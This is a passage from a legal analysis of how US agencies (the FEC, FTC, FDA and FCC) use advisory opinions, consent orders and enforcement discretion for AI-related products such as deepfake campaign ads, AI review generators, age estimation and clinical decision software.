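Under the original 1974 law, only federal officeholders, candidates and political committees could request an advisory opinion, and a person who followed one in good faith was presumed to be complying with the law. In 1976 Congress replaced the presumption with the present guarantee that a person who relies on an opinion in good faith will not face any sanction under the Act. In 1980 it opened the procedure to everyone and set the 60-day deadline.

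*Loper Bright* leaves the protection intact because of the 1976 change. If the law still provided only a presumption, a judge who read the Act differently from the FEC could find the presumption rebutted. Under the present law, a judge who concludes that the FEC was wrong still cannot punish the campaign that relied on it. Congress granted the immunity "notwithstanding any other provisions of law," so a judge who enforces it is following the statute. The same reasoning should protect the campaign if a private complainant sues it because the FEC did not act, since the remedy in that suit would also come from the Act.

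An opponent could attack the protection in two ways. The first is to have a court set the opinion aside. That should not expose a campaign to sanctions for what it did while the opinion stood, but the campaign could hardly claim good faith if it continued afterwards. The second is to argue that the FEC never had the power to issue the opinion, for example because it contained a new rule of law. The statute protects reliance on opinions that the FEC gives under section 30108, and the opponent could argue that an unauthorized opinion is not one of them. A judge would probably be reluctant to punish a campaign for failing to spot the FEC's mistake, but after *Loper Bright* the judge would decide independently whether the FEC had made one.

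The immunity also covers only sanctions under federal election law, including criminal penalties. It does not prevent the opponent from suing for defamation or override state laws on political deepfakes. A campaign could have a favorable FEC opinion on its cloned-voice video and still be fined in a state that requires a label.

*Loper Bright* has taken away much of the weight that unfavorable opinions had in court, but favorable ones are as useful as before to the people who requested them. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FEC advisory opinions qualified for *Chevron* deference, so a requester who challenged one had to show it was unreasonable. In *Unity08 v. FEC* (2010), a group that wanted to nominate a presidential ticket online challenged an opinion that it would have to register as a political committee. The same court allowed the suit, and the group won. After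 *Loper Bright*, a campaign told "no" about its AI video could bring a similar suit and would only have to persuade the judge that its own reading of the statute was better.

Congress also limited what the FEC can put in an opinion. The FEC may introduce a rule of law that is not already in the Act, or in the tax provisions on public financing of presidential campaigns, only as a regulation proposed through its formal rulemaking procedure. An opinion can therefore apply existing law to new facts but cannot create a new duty. For example, the FEC could decide whether the cloned voice amounts to fraudulent misrepresentation, which Congress has already banned, but it could not require the campaign to label AI-made ads, because neither the Act nor any FEC regulation requires a label.

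The same section forbids the FEC and its employees to issue "an opinion of an advisory nature" in any other way, so a staff lawyer cannot send the campaign an informal letter of assurance, even when the commissioners are unable to vote.

### Text messages, search ads and bitcoin

The FEC has issued advisory opinions since 1975, several of them on technology that Congress had not foreseen. The most instructive ones are about the rule that many campaign ads must state in a disclaimer who paid for them. FEC regulations exempt bumper stickers, pins, buttons, pens and "similar small items" on which a disclaimer would be inconvenient to print, as well as skywriting and other forms of advertising where a disclaimer is impracticable.

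In 2002, Target Wireless asked the FEC whether political ads sent by text message needed disclaimers (Advisory Opinion 2002-09). A message could hold only 160 characters, and a disclaimer would have used up much of that. The FEC compared text messages to bumper stickers and applied the exemption for small items, which didn't mention phones but did cover "similar" items. This allowed the FEC to answer without making new law, but the answer depended on a technical limit that phones would soon outgrow.

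Google raised the next version of the question in 2010 (Advisory Opinion 2010-19). Its search ads had 95 characters of text, and it proposed to show the sponsor's web address instead of the disclaimer and put the full disclaimer on the page that opened when someone clicked the ad. Four commissioners agreed that the plan was lawful but not on why, so the opinion approved it without adopting either exemption. The lack of an agreed reason did not weaken Google's protection. Other advertisers could copy the plan, but they could not tell how much of it they could change.

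Under current law, an opinion like this would have almost no influence on a judge interpreting the statute. The weight that courts give an agency's view under *Skidmore* depends on the reasoning behind it, and the Google opinion contained very little. But a requester's immunity does not depend on the opinion's reasoning, so a divided commission can use advisory opinions to approve a particular plan even when its members disagree about the law.

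In 2011 Facebook asked the FEC to confirm that the small, character-limited ads on its site were exempt from disclaimers (Advisory Opinion Request 2011-09). Some commissioners favored an exemption, and others would have required at least a link to a disclaimer. No draft won the four votes needed, so the FEC sent Facebook a letter instead of an opinion. The question stayed open through the 2016 election, when Russian operatives bought political ads on Facebook. In December 2017, in response to a different group's request, the FEC concluded that Facebook image and video ads did need disclaimers, although commissioners again gave different reasons. The FEC did not adopt a regulation on disclaimers for internet ads until 2022, 20 years after the text-message opinion.

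A second requester can succeed after a first has failed, as happened with bitcoin. In 2013 the Conservative Action Fund asked broadly about accepting and spending bitcoin, and no answer got four votes. In 2014 Make Your Laws PAC proposed a more cautious plan (Advisory Opinion 2014-02). It would accept no more than $100 in bitcoin from each contributor per election and would collect each contributor's name and other details. The FEC unanimously approved the contributions because the Act defines a contribution to include "anything of value," which covers bitcoin. The committee could also buy bitcoin as an investment but had to convert it to dollars before spending it. The commissioners could not agree on whether the committee could spend donated bitcoin directly, and left that question unanswered.

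The commissioners also disagreed about what they had decided. Three read the $100 cap as a condition of the approval, while Lee Goodman, then the chairman, thought that committees could accept larger amounts. The statute did not settle the question for other committees. A committee that stayed under $100 was plainly safe, but one that accepted $500 risked the FEC considering the difference material.

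An AI opinion would probably follow the same pattern. The FEC is most likely to answer a narrow question about a limited plan, such as using AI to translate a candidate's own speech into Spanish with an on-screen label. That answer would protect the campaigns that least need protection, because a campaign planning to fabricate statements by an opponent would be asking the commissioners to resolve their long-running disagreement over fraudulent misrepresentation.

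### The AI question nobody settled this way

In 2023 Dara Lindenbaum, who then chaired the FEC, suggested that a campaign could request an advisory opinion on AI. Lindenbaum said in Truthout's *FEC Faces Calls to Regulate Deceptive AI in Campaign Ads* that any new AI rule would probably come too late for the 2024 presidential election, but that the commission would have to answer a complete request within 60 days.

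None of the FEC's well-known advisory opinions deals with AI-generated content, and the agency has been unable to issue new ones since it lost its quorum. The advocacy group Public Citizen raised the issue by petitioning for a rule, which it could do without planning any ads of its own. In July 2026, House members Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer sent a letter to the FEC and three other federal bodies, including the Justice Department (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *Lawler, Gottheimer Urge Federal Agencies to Coordinate Against AI Threats*, 2026). They urged the agencies to prepare together for AI threats to the election and to learn more about AI companies' safeguards. Their letter could not have produced an advisory opinion because it concerned other people's conduct.

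Campaigns have had little reason to ask the FEC for an advisory opinion about deepfakes. The odds of a penalty are low, so a campaign that asks gives up surprise and risks a "no" in exchange for protection it may never need. A company that sells AI tools to many campaigns has more to gain, as Google did in 2010. It has no reason to hide its regular product, and its customers might be able to rely on the answer.

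### Asking a commission that cannot vote

Since May 2025 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) has lacked the quorum it needs to answer requests for advisory opinions. It had six members at the start of that year and three by the end of April, according to Garrett (2025), *Federal Election Commission*, a Congressional Research Service report. Sean Cooksey resigned to work for Vice President Vance, President Trump removed Ellen Weintraub, who disputes that he had the power to do so, and Allen Dickerson left at the end of his term. Trey Trainor, the last Republican, resigned in October 2025, leaving only Shana Broussard and Lindenbaum. By April 2026 the lapse was the longest in the FEC's history, and the commission had issued no advisory opinions since it began, Broussard (2026) wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*. The FEC issued 29 opinions during the previous election cycle, according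 to an opinion article in The Hill.

The FEC still accepts requests. On July 24, 2026, it published one from the Placer County Republican Central Committee in California, asking whether the committee could accept certain funds from the county elections office and how to report them. The public had until August 3 to comment, according to the FEC's weekly digest, *Week of July 20* (2026). Unless the committee granted more time, the 60-day deadline passed by late September with the FEC unable to vote. The request was numbered 2026-01, which indicates that nobody else had filed a complete request in the first half of an election year.

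Some requesters agree to wait, as the Coolidge Reagan Foundation did in February 2026 when it gave the FEC an extension on a 2025 request, according to *Week of February 9* (2026). Others get no opinion. By early 2021, after it had twice lost its quorum, the FEC listed two requests that had gone unanswered for that reason.

The commissioners offered more help in 2008, when only two members, one from each party, remained for six months. They met in public to discuss pending requests and gave general feedback without voting. Garrett reports that some election lawyers objected that the two had no authority to offer guidance. The FEC did not repeat the practice in later lapses in quorum, and the ban on advice outside the formal procedure makes it legally doubtful.

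An internal FEC rule, Directive 10, lets a depleted commission handle routine business such as approving contracts, but a motion fails if all the votes in favor come from one party. With only two commissioners left, both Democrats, the FEC could not do even this routine business, according to its Office of the Inspector General in *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the FEC for FY 2026* (2025). Staff still answer questions about filing reports, but nobody can give a campaign a binding assurance that its AI ad is lawful.

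A campaign that goes ahead without an answer may be at risk for years. The law stays in force while the commission lacks a quorum, and a restored commission can pursue old violations until the five-year limit on civil penalties expires. The Justice Department can bring criminal cases in the meantime. The law firm Perkins Coie predicted in *Federal Election Commission Loses Quorum* that other agencies and private litigants would have more reason to step in. Suing the FEC for an answer is unlikely to help, because the commission cannot authorize a defense without four votes. It told a judge in one case that it had no authority to argue the merits (*Notice of Lack of Quorum*, April 2026).

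Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026 for terms that expire in 2029 and 2031, according to Perkins Coie. The Senate did not act on the nominations until after the midterms. A committee held a hearing in November and approved both nominees on a party-line vote on December 1, and a Senate vote was due that month. Time was short because Democrats had won control of the next Senate and would be able to block them, Greenwood reported.

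Confirming new commissioners would let the FEC issue advisory opinions again but would not make answers quick or likely. With exactly four members, one objection would mean the requester gets a letter instead of an opinion, and one departure would again leave the commission unable to issue opinions. The new commissioners would also have less staff support. The FEC's Office of General Counsel, which reviews advisory opinion requests, lost 13 people between October 2024 and December 2025, according to the agency's inspector general.

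### Asking the FTC

The FTC gives advisory opinions under its own rules, and businesses seldom use them. A company can ask about something it proposes to do, and the commission will answer "where practicable" if the question is substantial or novel and has no clear precedent, or if it is of significant public interest. The commission has no deadline for answering. Staff can answer lesser questions.

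The FTC promises not to take action against a company that relied on the commissioners' advice in good faith, provided the company disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly if the commission withdraws the advice. This resembles the FEC's protection but is much weaker. The FTC can revoke its advice whenever it decides the public interest requires it, and the promise binds only the FTC, so a state attorney general could still sue over the same conduct. The promise does not cover advice from staff.

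The FTC also ordinarily declines requests that it could answer only after extensive investigation or testing, and many AI questions are of this kind. For example, a company might claim that its chatbot can detect skin cancer. Whether that claim is deceptive depends on how well the chatbot does so, which the FTC's lawyers cannot learn from a letter.

The FTC's rules on children's privacy offer a more specialized procedure, which has already been used for an AI product. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 generally requires websites to get a parent's permission before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The site must make a reasonable effort, "taking into consideration available technology," to ensure that the person agreeing is a parent. FTC regulations list acceptable methods, such as a credit card transaction or a signed form, and let anyone apply for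 approval of a new one. The FTC must publish the application for comment and is supposed to decide within 120 days.

In June 2023 the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which assigns age ratings to video games, and the technology companies Yoti and SuperAwesome asked the FTC to approve a method in which a parent takes a selfie and software estimates from the face whether the person is an adult. Unlike facial recognition, the software would not try to identify anyone. The FTC received more than 350 comments. Supporters argued that the method was at least as reliable as the existing ones, while opponents raised concerns about privacy, accuracy and children using deepfakes to pass as adults.

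In March 2024 the FTC denied the application "without prejudice," meaning that the applicants could file again. It did not decide whether age estimation satisfies the law. Yoti had submitted its software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology for testing, and the FTC expected the results to help it understand the method. In its first evaluation, published in May 2024, the institute tested six age-estimation programs and found that accuracy varied with the person's age, sex and region of birth, and with image quality.

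The results removed the FTC's stated reason for waiting, but the agency did not add age estimation to its list when it next revised the regulations, in January 2025. It did add a method that compares a parent's face with the photo on a government ID, which it had first approved in 2015 after an identity verification company applied. A method approved through one application can therefore become part of a binding rule that every website can use, though in that case it took about nine years.

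Age estimation remains neither approved nor ruled out as a method of obtaining parental consent. The list of approved methods is not exhaustive, so a website can use age estimation if it is confident that the method meets the general standard. But if the FTC disagrees, the website may find out only when the agency brings a case against it.

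## Enforcing case by case, or holding enforcement back

When an agency brings a case over a new kind of product, its lawyers have to explain how a general ban in an old statute, such as the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, applies to what one company did. Other companies then study the complaint to work out which facts mattered.

Case-by-case enforcement suits a technology that changes quickly, because the agency can wait for a problem instead of defining "deceptive" for products that don't exist yet. It also doesn't require notice and comment. But companies learn about the rule only after the agency has accused one of them of breaking it, and if the case settles, they don't know whether a court would have agreed.

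The FTC settles most of its cases through consent orders. The company accepts the terms, the FTC invites public comment for 30 days, and the commissioners then decide whether to make the order final. A company that breaks a final order faces civil penalties. The FTC can also seek penalties from other companies that knowingly copy a practice it has found unlawful, but Congress excluded consent orders from that power, so other companies can take a settlement as a warning but are not bound by it.

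### The case against Rytr

In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, of breaking the law by offering a tool that drafted product reviews. The software had 43 "use cases," including emails, blog posts and story plots. One, introduced in April 2021, was "Testimonial & Review." According to the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), which includes the commissioners' dissents, a subscriber could enter a few keywords or a product title, choose a tone, and receive up to three drafts at a time. For $29 a month, the subscriber could generate unlimited text of every kind.

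The FTC's main factual claim was that the software invented specific details unrelated to anything the subscriber had typed, so a subscriber who posted a draft unchanged would almost certainly be posting a false review. The FTC also found that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 had generated more than 1,000, and 630 had generated more than 100.

The FTC charged Rytr with giving other people the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, not with posting fake reviews or lying to its own customers. This theory goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.* (1922), in which a manufacturer sold clothing falsely labeled as wool to shops that knew the truth. The Supreme Court held the manufacturer responsible because it had supplied the means of deceiving the shops' customers. Earlier in 2024, the FTC had also proposed adding a form of supplier liability to its impersonation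 rule.

In a separate charge, the FTC called the review tool an unfair practice, which required weighing the likely harm to consumers against the tool's benefits. The FTC maintained that the tool had almost no benefits because it had little or no legitimate use.

The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson argued that courts had traditionally accepted the means-and-instrumentalities theory in only two kinds of case. In the first, a supplier sold goods that were deceptive in themselves or useful only for breaking the law, such as mislabeled art or punch boards made for illegal lotteries. In the second, a supplier wrote false sales material for people further down the chain to repeat, as the organizers of pyramid schemes do. Rytr's tool fit neither, since a customer could use it to draft an honest review. If the mere possibility of misuse were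 enough, Ferguson wrote, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would be liable too.

Holyoak thought an unfairness charge needed proof of harm or likely harm, and that the FTC had offered only speculation. The FTC had not identified a single Rytr draft that anyone had posted. Holyoak also thought the FTC had ignored the tool's benefits. For example, a draft review of a dog shampoo might mention shedding and remind a customer that the dog had started to shed more, and the customer could then correct the draft and post a more useful review. Holyoak considered the remedy too broad as well, because it stopped Rytr from helping anyone write a review, including honest customers.

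The pencil comparison is the weaker argument, because a pencil does not invent the contents of a review. Even if a subscriber kept only one of every three drafts, 10,000 drafts would yield more than 3,000 reviews, far more than one person could write from experience. Still, the FTC had to infer that people posted the reviews. Finding one false review online would have made its case much stronger.

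The FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 3–2 in December 2024 to make the order final. The order barred Rytr from selling or promoting any service for generating reviews or testimonials, and it was to last 20 years.

Holyoak's broader complaint was that the FTC can use settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject, and that other companies change their behavior anyway because they fear being next. *Loper Bright* makes this complaint more pressing because an agency that expects to lose an argument in court about a statute's meaning has more reason to settle. A small company, in turn, may accept a doubtful theory because fighting it would cost more than dropping one feature.

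### Why the FTC set the order aside

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that directed the FTC to review its final orders and seek to set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Ferguson, by then the chairman, and Mark Meador were the only commissioners. The FTC Act allows the agency to reopen an order when the facts or the law have changed or when the public interest requires it. The FTC relied on the public interest ground, and Rytr consented.

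In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners gave mainly legal reasons. They accepted that a supplier can be liable for providing deceptive marketing material, for selling an inherently deceptive product, or for supplying a customer who it knows, or has reason to know, will break the law. They concluded that the complaint against Rytr met none of these tests, because Rytr had not written any marketing material, its tool could produce an honest first draft, and the FTC had never alleged that Rytr knew of anyone publishing a false review. They also rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint showed no likely injury and was inconsistent about benefits, describing the tool as useless but also as writing reviews quickly and easily.

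The commissioners therefore concluded that the order did not benefit consumers. They reasoned that an order that corrects no violation can only burden the company, and that this one also burdened a young industry.

In December 2024 a majority of the FTC thought the complaint described a violation. A year later, without taking new evidence, a different majority thought the same complaint did not. This is a weakness of making policy through settlements. No court had tested the first decision, so the second commission could replace it without having to argue against a judge's opinion.

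The current FTC has made it fairly clear that it will not pursue the maker of a general writing tool just because some customers might misuse it. But by the commissioners' own reasoning, a company that learns a customer is posting thousands of fake reviews, and keeps supplying that customer, could still be liable. The commissioners also promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to deceive people or exaggerate what their AI can do, and cited the FTC's January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer."

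The lesson may not last, because a future commission could use the 2024 theory against another company. If that company fought the case, a judge would decide what "unfair" and "deceptive" mean without deferring to either commission.

### The power to leave a violation alone

When the FTC set aside the order, it concluded that it had no valid case against Rytr. Agencies often want to leave conduct alone without reaching that conclusion. An agency can announce that it will not enforce an old rule for now if it thinks a product breaks the letter of the rule but does no harm, or if it does not yet know whether the rule applies.

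The legal basis for holding enforcement back is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Texas and Oklahoma had sentenced prisoners to death by lethal injection, using drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved for medical use but not for executions. The prisoners asked the agency to put warnings on the drugs, seize them from prisons and recommend prosecutions. The FDA commissioner refused, saying that the agency's jurisdiction was unclear and that it would choose not to act even if its jurisdiction were clear, because state executions presented neither a serious danger to public health nor a blatant fraud.

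An appeals court ordered the FDA to act, and the Supreme Court reversed. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The agency has to weigh matters it understands better than a judge does, including how to spend its resources. An agency that declines to act also does not use its power against anyone's liberty or property. Its choice resembles that of a prosecutor who decides not to bring charges, which courts have long left to the executive branch.

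The Court never decided whether the FDA had jurisdiction over the drugs. So an agency facing a new technology can decline to act without deciding whether its statute covers the technology.

Congress can override the presumption by giving the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers. Courts might also review a non-enforcement policy so extreme that the agency has abdicated its duties under the statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion*.

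It also matters whether an agency declines to enforce in one case or in a whole category of cases. In the D.C. Circuit's *Crowley Caribbean Transport, Inc. v. Pena* (1994), a shipping company complained that a federal official had let a subsidized rival use foreign ships on a route to Panama. The official had reasoned that the rival's service did not "compete" with the company's under the statute. The judges held that, if this was a decision not to enforce, they could not review it, even though it rested on an interpretation of the law. Courts also do not review a prosecutor's decision to drop a case because the law seems too weak, though that is a legal judgment too.

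The judges distinguished general non-enforcement policies, which courts may review for legal soundness, from individual decisions not to enforce. A general policy is more likely to rest directly on a reading of the statute, usually comes with clearer reasons, and carries a greater risk that the agency is abdicating its statutory duties.

Suppose the FCC decided that a conversational AI agent is not an "artificial voice." If it wrote to one telemarketer that it would not pursue the company for that reason, a court would probably decline to review the decision. If it announced the same view to all telemarketers, a court could review it and would owe it no deference. A challenger would still need a concrete injury to sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not challenge federal guidelines on which immigrants to arrest, because the states had no legally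 recognized interest in the arrest of other people.

*Loper Bright* has little effect on a policy that openly relies on discretion, because the agency asks a judge to accept that it has other priorities, not that its reading of the statute is correct. But such a policy leaves the conduct unlawful.

### Children's voices

The FTC drew this line clearly when it applied its rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) to voice assistants. In 2013 it had added recordings of a child's voice to the personal information that a site needs a parent's consent to collect. Companies then asked whether they needed consent to record a child's spoken search request if their software converted it to text and deleted the recording almost at once.

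In the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017), the commissioners said that a company collects a child's voice recording under the rule even if it deletes the recording immediately. But the FTC promised not to bring a case over missing parental consent if the company used the recording only in place of written words and kept it only as long as it needed to carry out the request. The commissioners reasoned that voice commands help children who cannot write yet and people with disabilities, and that nobody was likely to use such a short-lived file to contact a child.

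The promise applied only if the company described the recordings and its deletion policy in its privacy policy. The company also could not use a recording to identify the child through voice recognition or to target advertising, and it could not share the file. The promise did not apply if the company asked the child to say something that was itself personal information, such as a name.

Because the FTC kept its strict reading of "collection," a company that failed a condition had to follow the full rule and could not argue that short-lived recordings never counted. The FTC could have reached nearly the same practical result by reading "collection" to exclude them. That would have helped companies more by making the conduct lawful, but it would also have let every company that stores children's voices argue that it kept them briefly enough to be exempt.

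The statement had no end date. The FTC wrote an exception for such recordings into the rule in 2025, more than seven years later.

### Checking ages before getting consent

Under the same rule, a site needs a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child, but checking whether a user is a child can mean collecting that information, such as a selfie. In February 2026 the commissioners voted 2–0 to suspend enforcement on this point, according to an FTC announcement.

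Under the FTC's *COPPA – Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting the Adoption of Age-Verification Technology*, a site can collect information to determine a user's age without first getting consent. It must use the information only for that purpose, delete it promptly, protect it, disclose the practice in its privacy policy, and share it only with companies that promise in writing to do the same. It must also take reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be reasonably accurate. The statement covers identity document checks and software that estimates age from a face or infers it from behavior.

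In 2024, the FTC declined to approve much the same technology when Yoti and its partners proposed using it to confirm that a consenting parent is an adult. The commissioners have now tolerated its use to find out whether a user is a child. A site that relies on the statement to estimate ages still does not know whether it can use the same software to accept a parent's consent.

Sites aimed mainly at children do not benefit from the statement, because they must treat every user as a child anyway. On other sites, if the software identifies a user as 11 years old, the operator knows it is dealing with a child and must follow the rest of the rule. An operator that breaks any other part of the rule in handling children's information loses the protection altogether.

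The 2026 promise is also limited, since the FTC noted that the statement creates no rights and that the agency can still bring individual cases. The FTC planned to start reviewing the rule within months, and the statement will last until the agency changes the rule on this point or withdraws the statement. Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026) describes the statement as the enforcement position of the current commissioners, which later ones may change.

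### Medical software that the FDA leaves alone

The FDA has made heavier use of this approach for medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA then chose to hold back enforcement on some software that falls just outside that exclusion.

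An app that teaches breathing exercises for relaxation falls outside the definition of a medical device, so its maker needs no FDA permission. If the maker adds that relaxation may help people live well with migraines, the app refers to a disease and is no longer excluded. The maker can still sell it, but only because the FDA has chosen not to enforce the law against such products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes this difference between software that Congress excluded and software that depends on the agency's discretion.

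In *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA announced that it "does not intend to examine" whether low-risk wellness products are devices, much as it left open whether it had jurisdiction in *Chaney*. The new version also covers some products that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin. They must be for wellness only, must not prompt users to take specific medical action, and must not show values like those doctors use unless the maker has validated them. The FDA cautioned that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

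Congress excluded software that advises doctors from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria, including that it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. Many AI systems give one answer instead of a list, and the FDA took the position in 2022 that software offering a single, specific output was a device.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that recommends a single option, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics can qualify. If the same program also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA will still oversee it as a device.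 A program that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble can also qualify, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

The FDA kept its older position that a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" fails the statute's criteria, and it did not declare that a single recommendation meets them. For this reason, FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the change significant but a bit confusing. Makers of such software therefore rely on the FDA's choice not to enforce, rather than on a legal exclusion, and a later FDA could demand premarket review without changing its reading of the statute.

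The FDA has already changed course on clinical decision support software. It once planned not to enforce the rules against software that informed the care of patients with non-serious conditions. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the final guidance in 2022 dropped that plan, leaving companies unsure whether the agency still followed it. On January 6, 2026, the agency updated both guidance documents without seeking public comment, as the National Law Review noted, and it replaced the one on decision support 23 days later.

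### Who can sue when the agency will not

The value of an agency's promise not to enforce a statute depends on whether anyone else can bring a case under it, and Congress set a different rule in each of the three main statutes.

| Statute | Who else can sue | What a promise from the agency is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Nobody under the Act itself, though states and consumers can sue under state laws | Nearly full protection from federal cases while the promise lasts |
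| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Anyone who receives an illegal call, and state attorneys general | Very little, since damages alone can ruin a caller |
| Federal Election Campaign Act | A person whose complaint the FEC mishandles can sue the FEC, and in some cases then the violator | Uncertain, because it depends on why the FEC did not act |

The FTC Act has no private right of action, so a consumer misled by a fake review cannot sue under it. When the FTC set aside the Rytr order, it removed the only threat the company faced under that Act. But every state has its own law against deceptive practices, and most let consumers sue. A state attorney general could still bring a case over the same tool and argue that the FTC's original decision was correct.

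COPPA lets states enforce the federal rule in federal court on behalf of their residents. Cooley points out that the FTC did not claim that its age-verification statement covers their suits. A site that collects selfies without a parent's consent is relying on 50 attorneys general to share the FTC's view, at least until the FTC amends the rule.

Private parties generally cannot enforce the medical device law that the FDA administers, but an injured patient can sue the manufacturer under a state's product liability law. A company that skipped FDA review because the agency did not insist on it will have no FDA decision to cite in its defense.

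Robocalls present the greatest risk. Recipients can claim $500 for each illegal call, and a court can raise that to $1,500 if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. A company that makes 10,000 illegal calls with a cloned voice could owe recipients between $5 million and $15 million, regardless of what the FCC says about its own enforcement plans. The FCC can also impose fines, as it did in 2024 over cloned-voice calls in New Hampshire.

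The FCC has a better way to protect callers. Congress let it exempt certain calls from the consent requirement, and a valid exemption makes those calls lawful, so nobody can sue over them. That is why the FCC proposed an exemption in 2024 for callers with speech or hearing disabilities.

### When the FEC does not act

The Federal Election Campaign Act falls between these two. Anyone can file a complaint with the FEC. If the commission dismisses the complaint or does not act on it within 120 days, the complainant can sue the FEC in federal court in Washington. If the judge rules that the FEC acted contrary to law and the FEC does not comply within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly.

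Here Congress seems to have reversed the presumption in *Chaney*, but the courts have restored much of it. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington held that it could not review a dismissal that followed a tied vote, because the commissioners who opposed the case had relied on their discretion not to prosecute. Circuit Barrister's *DC Circuit* (2018) reports that the majority thought the presumption against review applied, while the dissenting judge thought the commissioners had really applied the law to the facts and that the statute set a task specific enough for a court to check.

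Under that ruling, whether a deepfake case ends can depend on the reasons commissioners give for their votes. Suppose three of six commissioners vote against pursuing a case over a fake video of a candidate. If they say only that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation does not cover the video, a court can review that reading, and since *Loper Bright* it need not defer to them. If they add that the case is not worth the commission's time, the court may be unable to review the decision. Commissioners who doubt that their reading would survive review therefore have a reason to give both explanations.

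Without a quorum, the FEC cannot dismiss a complaint either, so the 120-day deadline becomes more important. Once it passes, a complainant could ask a judge to declare the delay unlawful. The FEC could not vote to comply within 30 days, which might allow the complainant to sue the campaign itself. The candidate shown in the video would probably have a strong enough interest to sue. A watchdog group would have more trouble, because such groups usually base their suits on being denied information that campaigns must disclose, and a deepfake case is about deception.

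This makes the FEC's inaction much less secure for a campaign than an advisory opinion, because inaction protects the campaign only until someone persuades a judge to review the FEC's reason for not acting.

### Later reversals and time limits

A company that relies on non-enforcement also has to consider that the next commission may enforce the law. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a site that collects a child's selfie relying on the FTC's 2026 statement could face a claim until 2031, two years after the next president takes office. Recipients of robocalls usually have four years to sue.

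If an agency announced a policy and then punished a company for following it, the company would have a strong argument that it had been treated unfairly. Courts require agencies to give fair notice before they impose penalties. In a case over a violation of an FTC rule, a judge setting the penalty must also consider how blameworthy the company was, and a company that met every condition in a published statement has a good argument that it was not to blame. But the defense is uncertain, and it doesn't protect against an order to stop, so a company that built a product around the FTC's decision to hold back enforcement might have to rebuild it.

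Conditions make the problem worse. The 2026 statement requires "reasonable steps" to choose an accurate method, so commissioners who disliked the policy could decide years later that a company's steps were not reasonable. A careful company would keep records of why it chose its software and when it deleted the data.

### Is it rewriting the statute?

Critics of broad non-enforcement argue that when an agency announces it will never enforce a requirement, it in effect repeals that requirement without Congress or public comment. They also cite the Constitution, which requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." People who relied on the law often cannot sue, because courts presume that they cannot review such decisions.

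In 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Days later President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended the delay several times that year. Companies that carried the app were breaking the law, but the president had assured them they would not be penalized.

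Defenders reply that every agency has more violations than staff to pursue them, so it has to hold back somewhere. A published policy at least tells companies and the public where the agency will hold back. An unpublished policy would have the same effect on enforcement but give critics nothing to challenge. Defenders can also argue that strict enforcement can produce odd results. The Supreme Court called it "implausible" that Congress had required the FDA to make sure states used only safe and effective drugs to execute people. Requiring a parent's consent before a site may check whether a user is a child would be nearly as odd, and it would discourage the checks that protect children.

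The two sides also disagree about what judges can usefully do. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2016), a law review article, notes that critics want judges to do more to check non-enforcement, although courts have traditionally left such choices to the executive branch. It suggests that court review should depend on whether the question is suitable for a court to decide, rather than on any exclusive power of the executive. By that test, a judge could reasonably ask whether the FTC has misread its rule, but would struggle to say how many lawyers it should assign to children's privacy.

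The objection is weakest against the FDA's policies on medical software. When Congress narrowed the definition of a device, it added that nothing in that part of the law limits the agency's power to "exercise enforcement discretion" over devices. Congress knew about this power and chose to leave it in place, although it probably did not foresee the FDA using it for AI that recommends a single drug.

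The objection is stronger against a policy that covers a whole class of companies, has no end date and replaces a rule the agency has the power to write. The FTC's statement on voice recordings was sensible, but the agency could have amended its own rule years earlier, and an amendment would have bound the states too. Its age-verification statement is better on this point because the FTC tied it to a review of the rule. But the FTC set no deadline for finishing that review, so the temporary policy could last as long as the commissioners choose.

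## Publishing an interpretive rule: the FEC on deepfake campaign ads

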